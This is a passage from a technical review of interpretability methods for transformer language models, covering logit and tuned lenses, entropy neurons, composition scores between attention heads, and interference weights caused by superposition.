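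Nostalgebraist's explanation is that each layer adds to its input, which tends to keep the stream in the same coordinates, and that the penalty on large weights during training favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither guarantees that the lens works. If each layer first rotated its input, a model could do exactly the same computation while the lens showed nonsense. Nostalgebraist also warned that the activations probably contain information that doesn't look like a token prediction. For example, when a sentence repeated the word "plasma", the lens showed the model predicting the repetition only in the last few layers.

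In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens failed on the GPT-Neo models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports more failures. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average frequency that the lens gave each token was off by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

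The tuned lens transforms the residual stream h into Ah + b, where A is a matrix and b a vector, and then applies the logit lens. A and b are trained separately for each layer to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. A corrects for the drift in coordinates between layers, and b approximates what the later layers add on average. This greatly reduces the logit lens's bias. But because A and b are fitted, the tuned lens is itself a probe and, like other probes, could rely on a correlate that the model ignores. Training it on the model's own output instead of outside labels reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

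Belrose and colleagues therefore tested the lens by intervention. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions that most affect the lens's output, then removed the variation along each one in the model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. However, even directions that barely affected the lens had some effect on the model, so the lens is better evidence that a direction matters to the model than that it doesn't.

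### What a high alignment establishes

If a direction matches a set of tokens far better than chance, it has a direct path to the output. Moving the activations along it changes those tokens' logits if nothing later interferes. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that multiplying the embedding by the unembedding, with no layers in between, often gives a higher score to common continuations, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

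The weights don't show how far the activations move along the direction in normal use, so the researcher has to measure this on real inputs. Real inputs can also change how the researcher interprets the weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that neurons that lower the logits of a set of tokens, such as years, fire far more often when the next token belongs to that set. These neurons probably temper a prediction that other neurons are making, but someone who knew only the weights might take their activity as a sign that no year was coming.

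Later components may also undo the effect. Elhage and colleagues found feed-forward units whose write-out vectors point nearly opposite to their read-in vectors. These units may delete information from the residual stream. In a 12-layer model that Oskin trained, a vector added before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction by the time it reaches the unembedding, while one added in the last third keeps up to eight tenths. Components also counteract each other. Across eighteen models, the total contribution against the predicted token was a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour.

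Near the end of the network, high alignment between a probe direction and the unembedding comes close to showing that the network uses that direction, if activations actually vary along it. The same alignment in an early layer is much weaker evidence.

### Why a low alignment does not show disuse

A direction in the middle of the network can strongly affect the output without resembling any unembedding row, because later layers can take it as input and produce something that does align with those rows. This is probably typical, since Oskin reports that models work mostly outside the directions that correspond to tokens and write the prediction into those directions only in the last few layers.

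Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to account for the later layers. For each layer, they calculate the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which the final stream changes with the stream at that layer. They average it over 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later positions in the text, and multiply the unembedding by the average. This gives one direction per token for that layer, which can replace the raw unembedding row in the comparison. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens requires no fitting.

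*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and judges the Jacobian lens better than the logit lens. This advantage may not extend to small models such as GPT-2, and the results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Averaging can also hide a direction that raises a token's logit in some contexts and lowers it in others, so low alignment with the lens's corrected directions doesn't prove that a probe direction is unused.

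### Neurons that act through the normalization

Low alignment can mislead even in the last layer, where no later component can transform the direction. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a last-layer neuron in a medium-sized GPT-2 model, which it calls an entropy neuron. This neuron had the 15th largest weights of any neuron, but its effect varied less from token to token than any other's. Training penalizes large weights, so such a neuron is unlikely to do nothing. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, σ rose sharply and the model became less certain of the next token, while the ranking of the tokens hardly changed.

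An entropy neuron can change the output even though the vector it adds to the stream has a dot product of zero with every row of the unembedding. In a simplified case, suppose the stream has length 3 and all of it affects the logits. The neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. The stream's length is now 5, and normalization divides by the length, so every logit shrinks to three fifths of its former value. If two tokens compete and their logits differed by 5, they now differ by 3, and the probability of the more likely token falls from 99.3 to 95.3 per cent.

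Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in the model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token. They did this once with σ free to change and once with σ held at its original value. Holding σ fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the change in loss.

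They also found that GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. These are the last dozen or so of the 768 directions given by a singular value decomposition of the unembedding, from about the 755th onward. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may help to create them, since a small Pythia model trained with dropout had lower singular values there than one trained without it. Changes in σ account for about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma.

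The neurons also affect predictions when the model runs normally. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, so that the model could predict the second copy very confidently. When they capped one entropy neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. On natural text with short repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20 per cent. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, raising the model's loss slightly when its prediction is right and lowering it a lot when a confident prediction is wrong.

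Baroni and colleagues later tested the explanation with their models in which σ is constant. Replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with constant σ. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this. Ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened the neurons somewhat.

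Entropy neurons may do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied cases where the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Ablating the entropy neurons switched the model from one source to the other more often than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons did. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor can't change which token ranks first, so some of this effect presumably comes from the part of the neurons' output that the unembedding does not map to zero.

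*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence differs before and after it is trained to be an assistant. It found largely the same entropy neurons in both versions, with very similar weights, and concluded that they can't explain the difference. That conclusion seems premature, because a neuron whose output weights have not changed can still fire more or less often if its inputs have changed, and comparing output weights would not detect this.

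## Comparing probe directions with the weights of later layers

Most directions in the middle of a transformer affect the output through later feed-forward units and attention heads. Each unit or head has its own read-in weights, which can be compared with a probe's encoding direction. For a feed-forward unit, the calculation is the same as for the unembedding, except that it uses the unit's input row instead of a token's row, and the gain of the normalization just before that unit. In a layer of 3,072 units that reads a stream of width 768, the largest cosine expected by chance is about 0.13.

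How the direction is prepared matters a good deal. Oskin found that dividing by the gain instead of multiplying by it, or leaving in the part of the direction that the normalization subtracts, produced one that suppressed the unit it was supposed to excite.

The dot product gives the change in the unit's input, but the output can move the opposite way. Many transformers use a function called GELU, which falls slightly as its input rises toward about −0.75 and then climbs. Raising the input from −2 to −1 lowers the output from −0.05 to −0.16, while raising it from 1 to 2 increases the output from 0.84 to 1.95. In the 12-layer model that Oskin trained, about 60 per cent of inputs to units lay on the falling part. So a direction can closely match a unit's row of weights and still have almost no effect on the unit's output on most text.

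Many newer models use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. A probe direction must then be compared with two rows of weights per unit, and the product can be negative. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, nearly half of the components with a prediction had negative activations. When Oskin amplified these components, the tokens favoured by their write-out weights moved in the expected direction in only 11 and 4 per cent of cases respectively. Accounting for the sign of the activation made the predictions correct for 96 to 97 per cent of all the components tested.

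### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head has a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix, and a direction can matter to one of them without mattering to the others. Let x_d be the stream at the position that attends and x_s the stream at a position it might attend to. Leaving out normalization and a constant factor, the head computes:

```
score(d, s) = (W_Q x_d) · (W_K x_s) = x_dᵀ W_QK x_s       with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K
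output at d = sum over s of attention(d, s) × W_OV x_s    with W_OV = W_O W_V
```

W_O holds the weights the head uses to write its output. The softmax function turns the scores into attention values that are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose a variable moves x_d a distance t along its encoding direction e. The score for each source position changes by t(eᵀ W_QK x_s), which depends on what is at that position. If the change is the same for every source, attention does not change, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A large W_Q e therefore does not by itself show that the variable affects where the head attends.

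If the variable is at the source position, it can change the attention score by t(x_dᵀ W_QK e), which affects how much the head attends there. It can also change what the head copies, by t(W_OV e) times the attention. This second effect nearly disappears when the attention is close to zero, however well e matches the value matrix. The head writes the copied variable along W_OV e, which may point in quite a different direction from e.

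Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in small transformers, show the difference between information a head uses through its key matrix and information it copies through its value matrix. In a text that contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an early head adds information to the residual stream at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head's query matches this information through the key matrix, so the head attends to "Potter" and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. A probe at "Potter" could decode the previous token, but the network uses that information only to decide where to attend, and the induction head copies the identity of "Potter" itself. Someone who compared the probe with the value matrix alone might conclude that the head ignores the previous token.

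The separation also causes mistakes in small models. What a head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on whether it is attending from "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues point out that a single head that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

A researcher can separate a direction's effect on attention patterns from its effect on the heads' values by saving the attention patterns from a normal run and holding them fixed while changing the activation along that direction. Any effect that still passes through the heads must go through their values.

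### Composition scores

The same comparison works between whole components. Elhage and colleagues defined a composition score for how much of what an earlier head can write is available to a later one:

```
composition score = ‖W_later W_earlier‖ / (‖W_later‖ × ‖W_earlier‖)
```

The double bars are the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. W_earlier is the earlier head's W_OV. W_later is the transpose of the later head's W_QK when testing its queries, W_QK when testing its keys, and W_OV when testing its values. Replacing W_earlier with a single encoding direction e gives ‖W_later e‖ / (‖W_later‖ × ‖e‖), which tests a probe in the same way.

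Two random matrices score above zero, at about 0.036 in a stream of width 768. Elhage and colleagues estimated this baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it. In their two-layer model, most pairs of heads scored well below the baseline, so most heads seem to read little of what other heads write. The clearest exception was the connection from the previous-token head to the keys of the induction heads.

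They later found that their software had multiplied the matrices in the wrong order. The corrected scores kept that connection but added others, including one that runs to two of the induction heads from a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a separate test that did not use the scores, they removed the contribution of all paths in which one head's values feed another's, holding the attention patterns fixed, and the model's predictions got only slightly worse.

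### Low-rank channels between heads

The score did not work well on larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it on GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues had already established how certain heads interact. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" occurs twice, and inhibition heads pass this information to a mover head, which then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary". Yet the pairs of heads known to interact in this way did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

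A head's W_OV has 64 independent directions, but two heads may communicate through only one or two of them. Merullo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to split each W_OV into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and scored every component separately. In one inhibition head, one component's score for its connection to the mover head was five standard deviations above the average of all 64. The duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

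They then tested these channels by editing the weights. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", a difference that averaged about 0.7. Deleting the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head generally lowered it by 7 to 14 per cent, although for one of the four heads the deletion made little difference. Keeping only the highest-scoring component in each inhibition head left a difference of about 0.3, whereas keeping only the component with the largest singular value left 0.04. So the direction along which a head writes most strongly need not be the one that matters for a given later head.

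They also replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the component's output direction. This switched the mover head's attention between the first and the second name, whatever the names were, so the channel carries a name's position. When they patched the inhibition channels between prompts that differed only slightly, the model lost 97.5 per cent of its preference for the right name and changed its answer to the other name in 35 per cent of cases. For a direction that other researchers had optimized for this purpose, the figures were 111.5 and 45.1 per cent.

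The channels also matter in a task with a different sentence pattern, where the model had to name the item missing from the second of two lists. Merullo and colleagues set three inhibition components to values chosen according to the position of the right answer, and accuracy with three items rose from 64 to 86 per cent.

These are strong results for a method that starts from weights, but the researchers already knew which heads to examine. When they used the decomposed score to look for new connections, they found another head with a strong link to the mover head's attention, but steering along that link had only a slight average effect, which varied from example to example. The method also missed a well-established connection, from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, for which no component stood out in GPT-2. The query and key scores assume a fixed W_QK, which many newer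 models lack because they rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa and colleagues take the opposite approach and give all 64 directions equal weight. They object that the composition score favours directions with large singular values and can change when the same computation is written with differently scaled matrices. Their measure, the projection kernel, ignores scale. It compares the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to with the 64-dimensional subspace that another head's query, key or value matrix reads from:

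```
projection kernel = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄
```

The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. If the subspaces share exactly five directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel is 5. Two random subspaces of this size in a stream of width 768 have a kernel of about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even one extra shared direction would be easy to distinguish from chance.

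In a two-layer model, the kernel was high only for the two pairs that joined a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. Only one of these pairs stood out on the composition score, which was also fairly high for many other pairs. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlations between the two measures were 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure. Researchers usually look only at the top pairs, so the connections they find depend largely on which measure they use.

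The kernel's top 20 connections to queries included links from an inhibition head to a mover head and to two backup mover heads, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. Weight alignment may therefore help predict which components compensate for a loss. The kernel's top connections to values were much harder to interpret, and only one of them linked two heads with known roles.

Yamagiwa and colleagues judge the kernel better partly because it links more of the heads whose roles are known. This evidence is reasonable but somewhat limited, since most of those roles come from a single task and a link between two unlabelled heads may be real. Because the kernel uses the query and key matrices separately, it has the practical advantage of also working for models that rotate queries and keys. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it recovered known relationships in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B too.

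For a probe, the equivalent measure is the share of the encoding direction's squared length that lies in the subspace a head reads from. A random direction has a share of 64/768 on average, or about 8 per cent. As with the kernel, a high share means the head could take in the variable, but calculating how strongly requires the singular values.

### Signals that determine attention on a particular prompt

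A connection in the weights may carry nothing on a given prompt, and some exist only because features overlap. A newer line of work therefore combines the weights with the activations. It starts by splitting W_QK into singular components, which turns a head's score into a sum:

```
score(d, s) = sum over i of  σ_i × (u_i · x_d) × (v_i · x_s)
```

Here u_i and v_i are the directions that the i-th component reads at the two positions, and σ_i is its singular value. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found that a few terms usually make up most of the score. The directions in those terms causally affected where heads attended and how well GPT-2 did the "John and Mary" task. A researcher can compare a probe's encoding direction with these few directions, instead of with the whole matrix, to find out whether the variable helped determine a head's attention between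 two particular positions.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed this into a method for finding low-dimensional signals with a provable causal effect on attention. The method traces which earlier components supplied the signals and needs only one run of the model per prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the method and identifies two faults in the earlier version. The earlier version searched for the directions separately from the components that supplied them, which gave signals with more dimensions than necessary. It also replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, which led it to include components that did not really contribute to the result.

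*Beyond Components* (2025) extends the decomposition to feed-forward layers. Even in GPT-2's mover heads, only a few of the singular directions contributed meaningfully to the task, and several computations shared the same head. A probe direction may therefore align with a head that is essential to a task and still play no part in that task.

### How the wrong frame can hide a connection

To interpret a direction, researchers often translate it into a list of tokens by taking its dot product with a set of reference vectors, one per token, called a frame here. The unembedding is one such frame, but Oskin argues that it is wrong for the middle of the network and builds a separate frame for each layer, without any training. A token's reference vector is the average input to that layer's feed-forward units, over many texts, when the token is at a given position.

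Two strongly connected units can look unrelated if their weights are translated into token scores using different sets of vectors. Suppose the unembedding rows of two tokens are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while their average vectors at layer 6 are (0, 1) and (0, −1). An earlier unit writes (0, 1), and a unit in layer 6 has the input row (0, 1), so the connection between them is strong. The first unit scores 0 on both tokens when translated through the unembedding, while the second scores 1 and −1 when translated through the layer 6 averages. Using the layer 6 averages for both units gives identical scores.

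Oskin found the same thing in the trained model. Scoring the writing component through the unembedding and the reading component through its own layer's frame gave a correlation of −0.02. Scoring both in the reading component's frame gave +0.28 for the same connections and beat a matched random control in 76 per cent of cases. The first result alone would have looked like good evidence that the components were unconnected.

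A null result like this is therefore weak evidence until the researcher has checked the frame. Multiplying the write-out vector directly by the input row avoids the problem because it involves no tokens. A researcher using a probe direction also needs to estimate it from the activations that reach the reader. When Oskin added a vector to the stream before the fourth of the model's twelve layers, the resulting change had a cosine of 0.89 with that vector one layer later, but only 0.25 at the end of the network. The vector was still present at the end, but the later layers' responses to it made up most of the change.

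The frame also affects how well a unit's weights predict which tokens activate it. Oskin substituted each of 512 common tokens into the same position in a set of texts and recorded which tokens activated each unit most. Translating the unit's input row through the layer's own frame recovered the top eight tokens with 58.9 per cent accuracy after correction for chance. Translating the same row through the unembedding recovered 7 per cent of them, compared with 1.6 per cent expected from guessing.

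This success is confined to the strongest inputs, and for the top 256 tokens the weights did worse than chance. This seems to be because GELU reverses the order of inputs below −0.75. In a model trained with a sigmoid function, which always rises with its input, agreement was 78.0 per cent for the top eight and 82.4 per cent for the top 256, about as high as measurement noise allows. The rows of attention heads' value matrices, which are not followed by an activation function, also did well throughout.

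Even in the right frame, a similar pattern of inputs does not prove that two units are connected. An earlier and a later unit may be active together only because both respond to the same thing. Oskin found that a score based on this resemblance ranked a unit's inputs about as well as a score based on actual connections. The scores differed only when Oskin deleted 24 earlier components at once, where the connection score predicted some of the damage and the resemblance score predicted essentially none.

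In the 12-layer model, the write-out vectors aligned with the unembedding no better than chance until layer 8, counting from zero.

### Contributions that cancel

Adding up the sizes of a direction's dot products with all the components that read it can greatly exaggerate its effect, because contributions with opposite signs cancel. Across Oskin's eighteen models, the median ratio of opposing to net contributions was seven to one, and this cancellation changes how many components appear to matter. In the 12-layer model, where the ratio was about twenty to one, 53 components accounted for 90 per cent of the net contribution to a typical prediction, but the count rose to 23,971 when signs were ignored. Much of the cancelling activity appears to be routine, since a fixed linear function of a layer's input accounts for about three quarters of what the layer adds, whatever the model is about to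 predict.

Removing components gave even smaller numbers. Deleting the top 13 was typically enough to change the prediction. A search also found sets of about eight components that could produce the original prediction with every other component at that position set to zero, whereas eight random components never did. In twelve models trained by other groups, the typical set size was between two and sixteen.

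However, the network may still use a component outside such a set. Searches from two different starting points often found different sets for the same prediction, and about a fifth of these pairs had no component in common. The count also includes only direct contributions to the output, so it misses components that act entirely through others. Deleting the top components lowered the predicted token's logit by only about half as much as their contributions implied, because the remaining components made up the difference.

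### Driving a unit through its own weights

The most direct way to test a unit's read-in row is to add it to the stream. Oskin took the read-in row of a unit in layer ten, adjusted it for normalization, and added the resulting direction to the stream at layer eight. The unit's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and the token it promotes, "around", went from rank 1,116 to rank 32. Setting the unit's write-out weights to zero removed 90 per cent of the effect. Over twelve units, it removed 86 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for directions estimated from the units' activations.

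In another experiment, Oskin started with a random direction that later layers did not read. Adding this vector at layer eight promoted an unrelated token by a factor of only 1.1. Oskin then added a unit in layer ten that read the vector and wrote the token's unembedding direction. The unit had no effect without the vector, but the two together promoted the token by a factor of 3.5.

Input weights can also be built from a layer's own vectors. Oskin took a rarely active unit and set its input weights from the layer's average vector for one token and its output weights from the unembedding row of another. The second token then rose from rank 578 to rank 1 wherever the first occurred, while the model's loss on other text rose by only a quarter of one per cent.

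These interventions confirm that the weights identify working paths. They are less informative about ordinary use, because one experiment pushed a unit by 24 standard deviations, far outside its normal range, and the other two used readers built from scratch.

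## Large weights that do little work

A variable's encoding direction can have a large product with a reader's weights, but the connection may still do almost nothing on real text, or even make the network's predictions worse. Many such connections are by-products of superposition, and they can mislead anyone who uses single dot products or composition scores to compare directions with weights.

### Where unneeded connections come from

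Suppose a layer stores three features in two dimensions, with encoding directions 120 degrees apart:

```
f1 = (1, 0)     f2 = (−½, √3/2)     f3 = (−½, −√3/2)

h = x1 f1 + x2 f2 + x3 f3
```

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. A later unit that recovers x1 has f1 as its read-in weights, so its input is x1 − ½x2 − ½x3. Only the weight of 1 is needed to recover x1. The two weights of −½ arise because the directions are not orthogonal. With one such unit per feature, there are nine virtual weights. Six of them are interference weights, and no arrangement of three directions in a plane makes all six zero.

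The interference does little harm if the features are rarely active. When only x2 is active, with a value of 1, the unit for x1 receives −½. If the unit applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the error disappears. Errors remain when features are active together. For example, if x1 and x2 are both 1, the unit outputs ½ instead of 1.

Suppose each of the three features is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on about 0.03 per cent of inputs. A network that stored only two features, at right angles, would miss the third on 1 per cent of inputs, over 30 times as often. If each feature were active half the time, both designs would fail on half the inputs, so there would be no advantage. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) gives the general rule that the chance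 of two features being active together shrinks with the square of the chance that one is.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A linear probe lacks this nonlinear step, so in this case it is weaker than the network's own readers, although the usual worry is that a probe is more powerful.

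### A toy model of interference

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the problem in networks where they knew which connections the task required. Their first network compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and had to reproduce each one at the output. The task required only 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights, those connecting each feature to itself. They then trained a second copy from a different random start. The required weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

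Size alone separates needed weights from interference weights fairly well in that network, so a second one was built to make the separation harder. It passed 128 features through 16 dimensions and had to apply a known matrix that connects features only within eight groups. The two kinds of weight overlapped in size in this network, as they seem to in real language models.

In another variant, two sets of 100 features never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This fits the arithmetic above, since overlap between features does no harm if they are never active together. A very large weight may therefore connect two features because they never occur together.

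Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the value it would have in an ideal network that had room for every feature. The other measures how the loss changes when the weight is deleted. Both require a lot of computation, because a model with ten million features has 100 trillion feature pairs. Substitutes that require less include the weight's size, how often the features it connects are active together, and its average contribution. In the toy model, these substitutes were more promising for finding the weights that matter most to the loss than for finding every needed weight.

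Subtracting the interference may not always make sense. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles them both, so it can't be split into one part for each.

Interference is much less of a problem when explaining a network's output on a single prompt. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and an inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its weights. Researchers can therefore trace a prediction through the active features alone, producing an attribution graph. To describe the whole network, they have to interpret the weights between all features, because they can't use a single prompt to exclude inactive ones. Olah and colleagues think interference may be the fundamental bottleneck in describing the whole network, and they developed attribution graphs largely to avoid interference.

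They present all this as preliminary and with low confidence. They are also not fully convinced that interference weights are safe to ignore. These weights are real connections and may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

### Measuring what a weight does

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found large weights that do little work in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalization, so its virtual weights need no correction for a changing scale. They re-expressed its feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input through features that are easier to interpret. They then multiplied out the matrices to get about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features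 and logits.

They scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predictions, for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with the weight and without it:

```
effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)
```

Here a lists what the weight contributes to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of those contributions when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p. For a weight w that leads to a single logit, this becomes:

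```
effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)
```

Here s is the activity of the weight's source, and p is now the probability of the one token the weight affects. Suppose s = 1 for two weights. One weight is 5, and its token has a probability of one in a million. The other is 1, and its token has a probability of 0.3. Their effectiveness is 0.0000125 and 0.105 respectively, so the smaller weight is 8,400 times as effective.

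Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is deleted. For a weight that leads to a single logit, it is the average of:

```
ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))  +  sw, if the token is the correct next one
```

When s and w are positive, the logarithm is negative, because deleting the weight frees probability for other tokens. A positive weight to a token that never comes next can therefore only do harm.

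Effectiveness is a better measure of use than helpfulness, because a variable that makes predictions worse still changes them. Helpfulness is closer to measuring whether training would have favoured the connection. The general formula for effectiveness also works for a probe's encoding direction, if *a* lists the changes in the logits that the variable causes through the direct path to the output.

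Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every weight in one pass over about 537 million tokens. Calculating helpfulness takes little computation for weights that lead straight to the logits, but far more for the others. They estimated helpfulness across the whole model from a random sample of 7,765 weights and a billion tokens.

### Which large weights matter

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, after "T", which is more likely than "E" to follow "IN".

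Size is a poor guide to effectiveness here because the weights from "IN" vary far less in size than in effectiveness. The median weight is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the maximum.

Other parts of the model gave different results. The largest weights of one feature that responds to Chinese text are on fragments of Chinese characters, and they are helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights lead to Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic ones down the list, but leaves some harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones.

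Large weights can also have little effect because another path nearly cancels them. A feature that is active on line breaks in computer code gets its largest positive weights from the token's position in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, and the two together supply at most about 30 per cent of what is needed to activate it. The most effective weights turned out to be negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding to those tokens.

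Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. But Turner and colleagues found only helpful weights among the most effective ones, and in each family of weights the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. In the random sample, 47.6 per cent of weights were helpful on average, 12.7 per cent had no effect, and the remaining 40 per cent or so were harmful on average. The harmful weights do little damage, since the helpful weights' total effect on the loss was about 13 times theirs.

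Deleting the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and deleting 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Deleting 85 per cent still left about 50 million weights in a model that started with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1 per cent, roughly the original parameter count, hurt performance badly. The researchers estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness and 13.6 per cent for 99 per cent. These figures add up the effects of deleting weights one at a time, so they leave out any interactions between weights deleted together.

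Many weights remain unclassified. A weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so even a billion tokens may not establish whether its average effect is positive. No cut-off separates helpful from harmful weights in the middle range of effectiveness. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the choice of features and that a better scoring method would not help much. For example, if a model handled parts of speech as groups, a description made of single tokens would need many separate weights.

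A weight that has no effect on ordinary text could matter on unusual input, so a low effectiveness score is evidence of disuse only for the kind of text the researchers tested.

### Strong connections that do hold

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about large weights. They studied transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and assumed that a connection is meaningful only if it is an outlier, much stronger than the feature's other connections. They used the outliers to list tokens that should activate each feature, either directly or through features in earlier layers. Then they ran each token alone through the model and kept only those that activated the feature.

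The method produced confirmed descriptions for 58.8 per cent of the features in GPT-2, 32.7 per cent in Gemma and 25.4 per cent in Llama. In tests on Gemma, its descriptions were usually at least as clear as those from methods that use large collections of text, but they more often missed some of what activates a feature.

One example is a feature in layer 20 of Gemma that responds to the word "all". Two of its strongest connections from earlier features also appear in the attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". One comes from a layer 18 feature whose strongest token weights are for "All", "all" and "ALL". But the layer 20 feature's own strongest token weights are for "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. So some of this feature's largest weights were informative and others were apparently noise.

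In another failure, a feature for insects that live on plants received one of its strongest connections from a feature for lists of frequently asked questions. A feature for code that draws charts received a strong and plausible connection from a feature for words such as "plots", but those words alone did not activate the chart-code feature. The connection may matter only within code, which a test on single words can't show. The weights were noisiest in the middle layers, where many features respond only in specific contexts.

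These results contradict those from the tiny model less than they might seem to. The percentages count features with at least one confirmed token, not strong connections that proved real, and the confirmation step removed many strong connections that weren't real. The evidence that strong connections between features hold across contexts is mostly a handful of examples, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the connections for "all" appear in every context. An outlier in the weights is a good place to start looking, but its effect still needs to be tested on the running model.

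### Learning which weights to keep

One response to interference is to learn a ranking of the weights instead of choosing a formula to rank them. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives each weight an adjustable score. At every training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring weights and suppresses the rest, then adjusts the scores to reduce the resulting loss. Because k varies, the final ranking has to work whether someone keeps ten weights or ten thousand. The method is named after Russian dolls because each smaller set of weights fits inside the larger ones.

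They tested the method on their own version of the toy model, with 128 features and 16 dimensions. It did far better than the substitutes Olah and colleagues had tried, which were size, joint activity and average contribution. Under the best version of the ranking, the network had a lower loss with only the top-ranked weights than with all of them, as one would expect if the deleted weights were harmful.

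A gradient-based method, however, was better at recovering the connections in the original task. The most useful weights in a compressed network may differ from those an uncompressed network would have, so the better method can depend on which of the two definitions of interference is used. The toy model has only 16,384 virtual weights, and it is not yet known whether the approach can sort the hundreds of millions in even a tiny language model.

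### Training with most weights at zero

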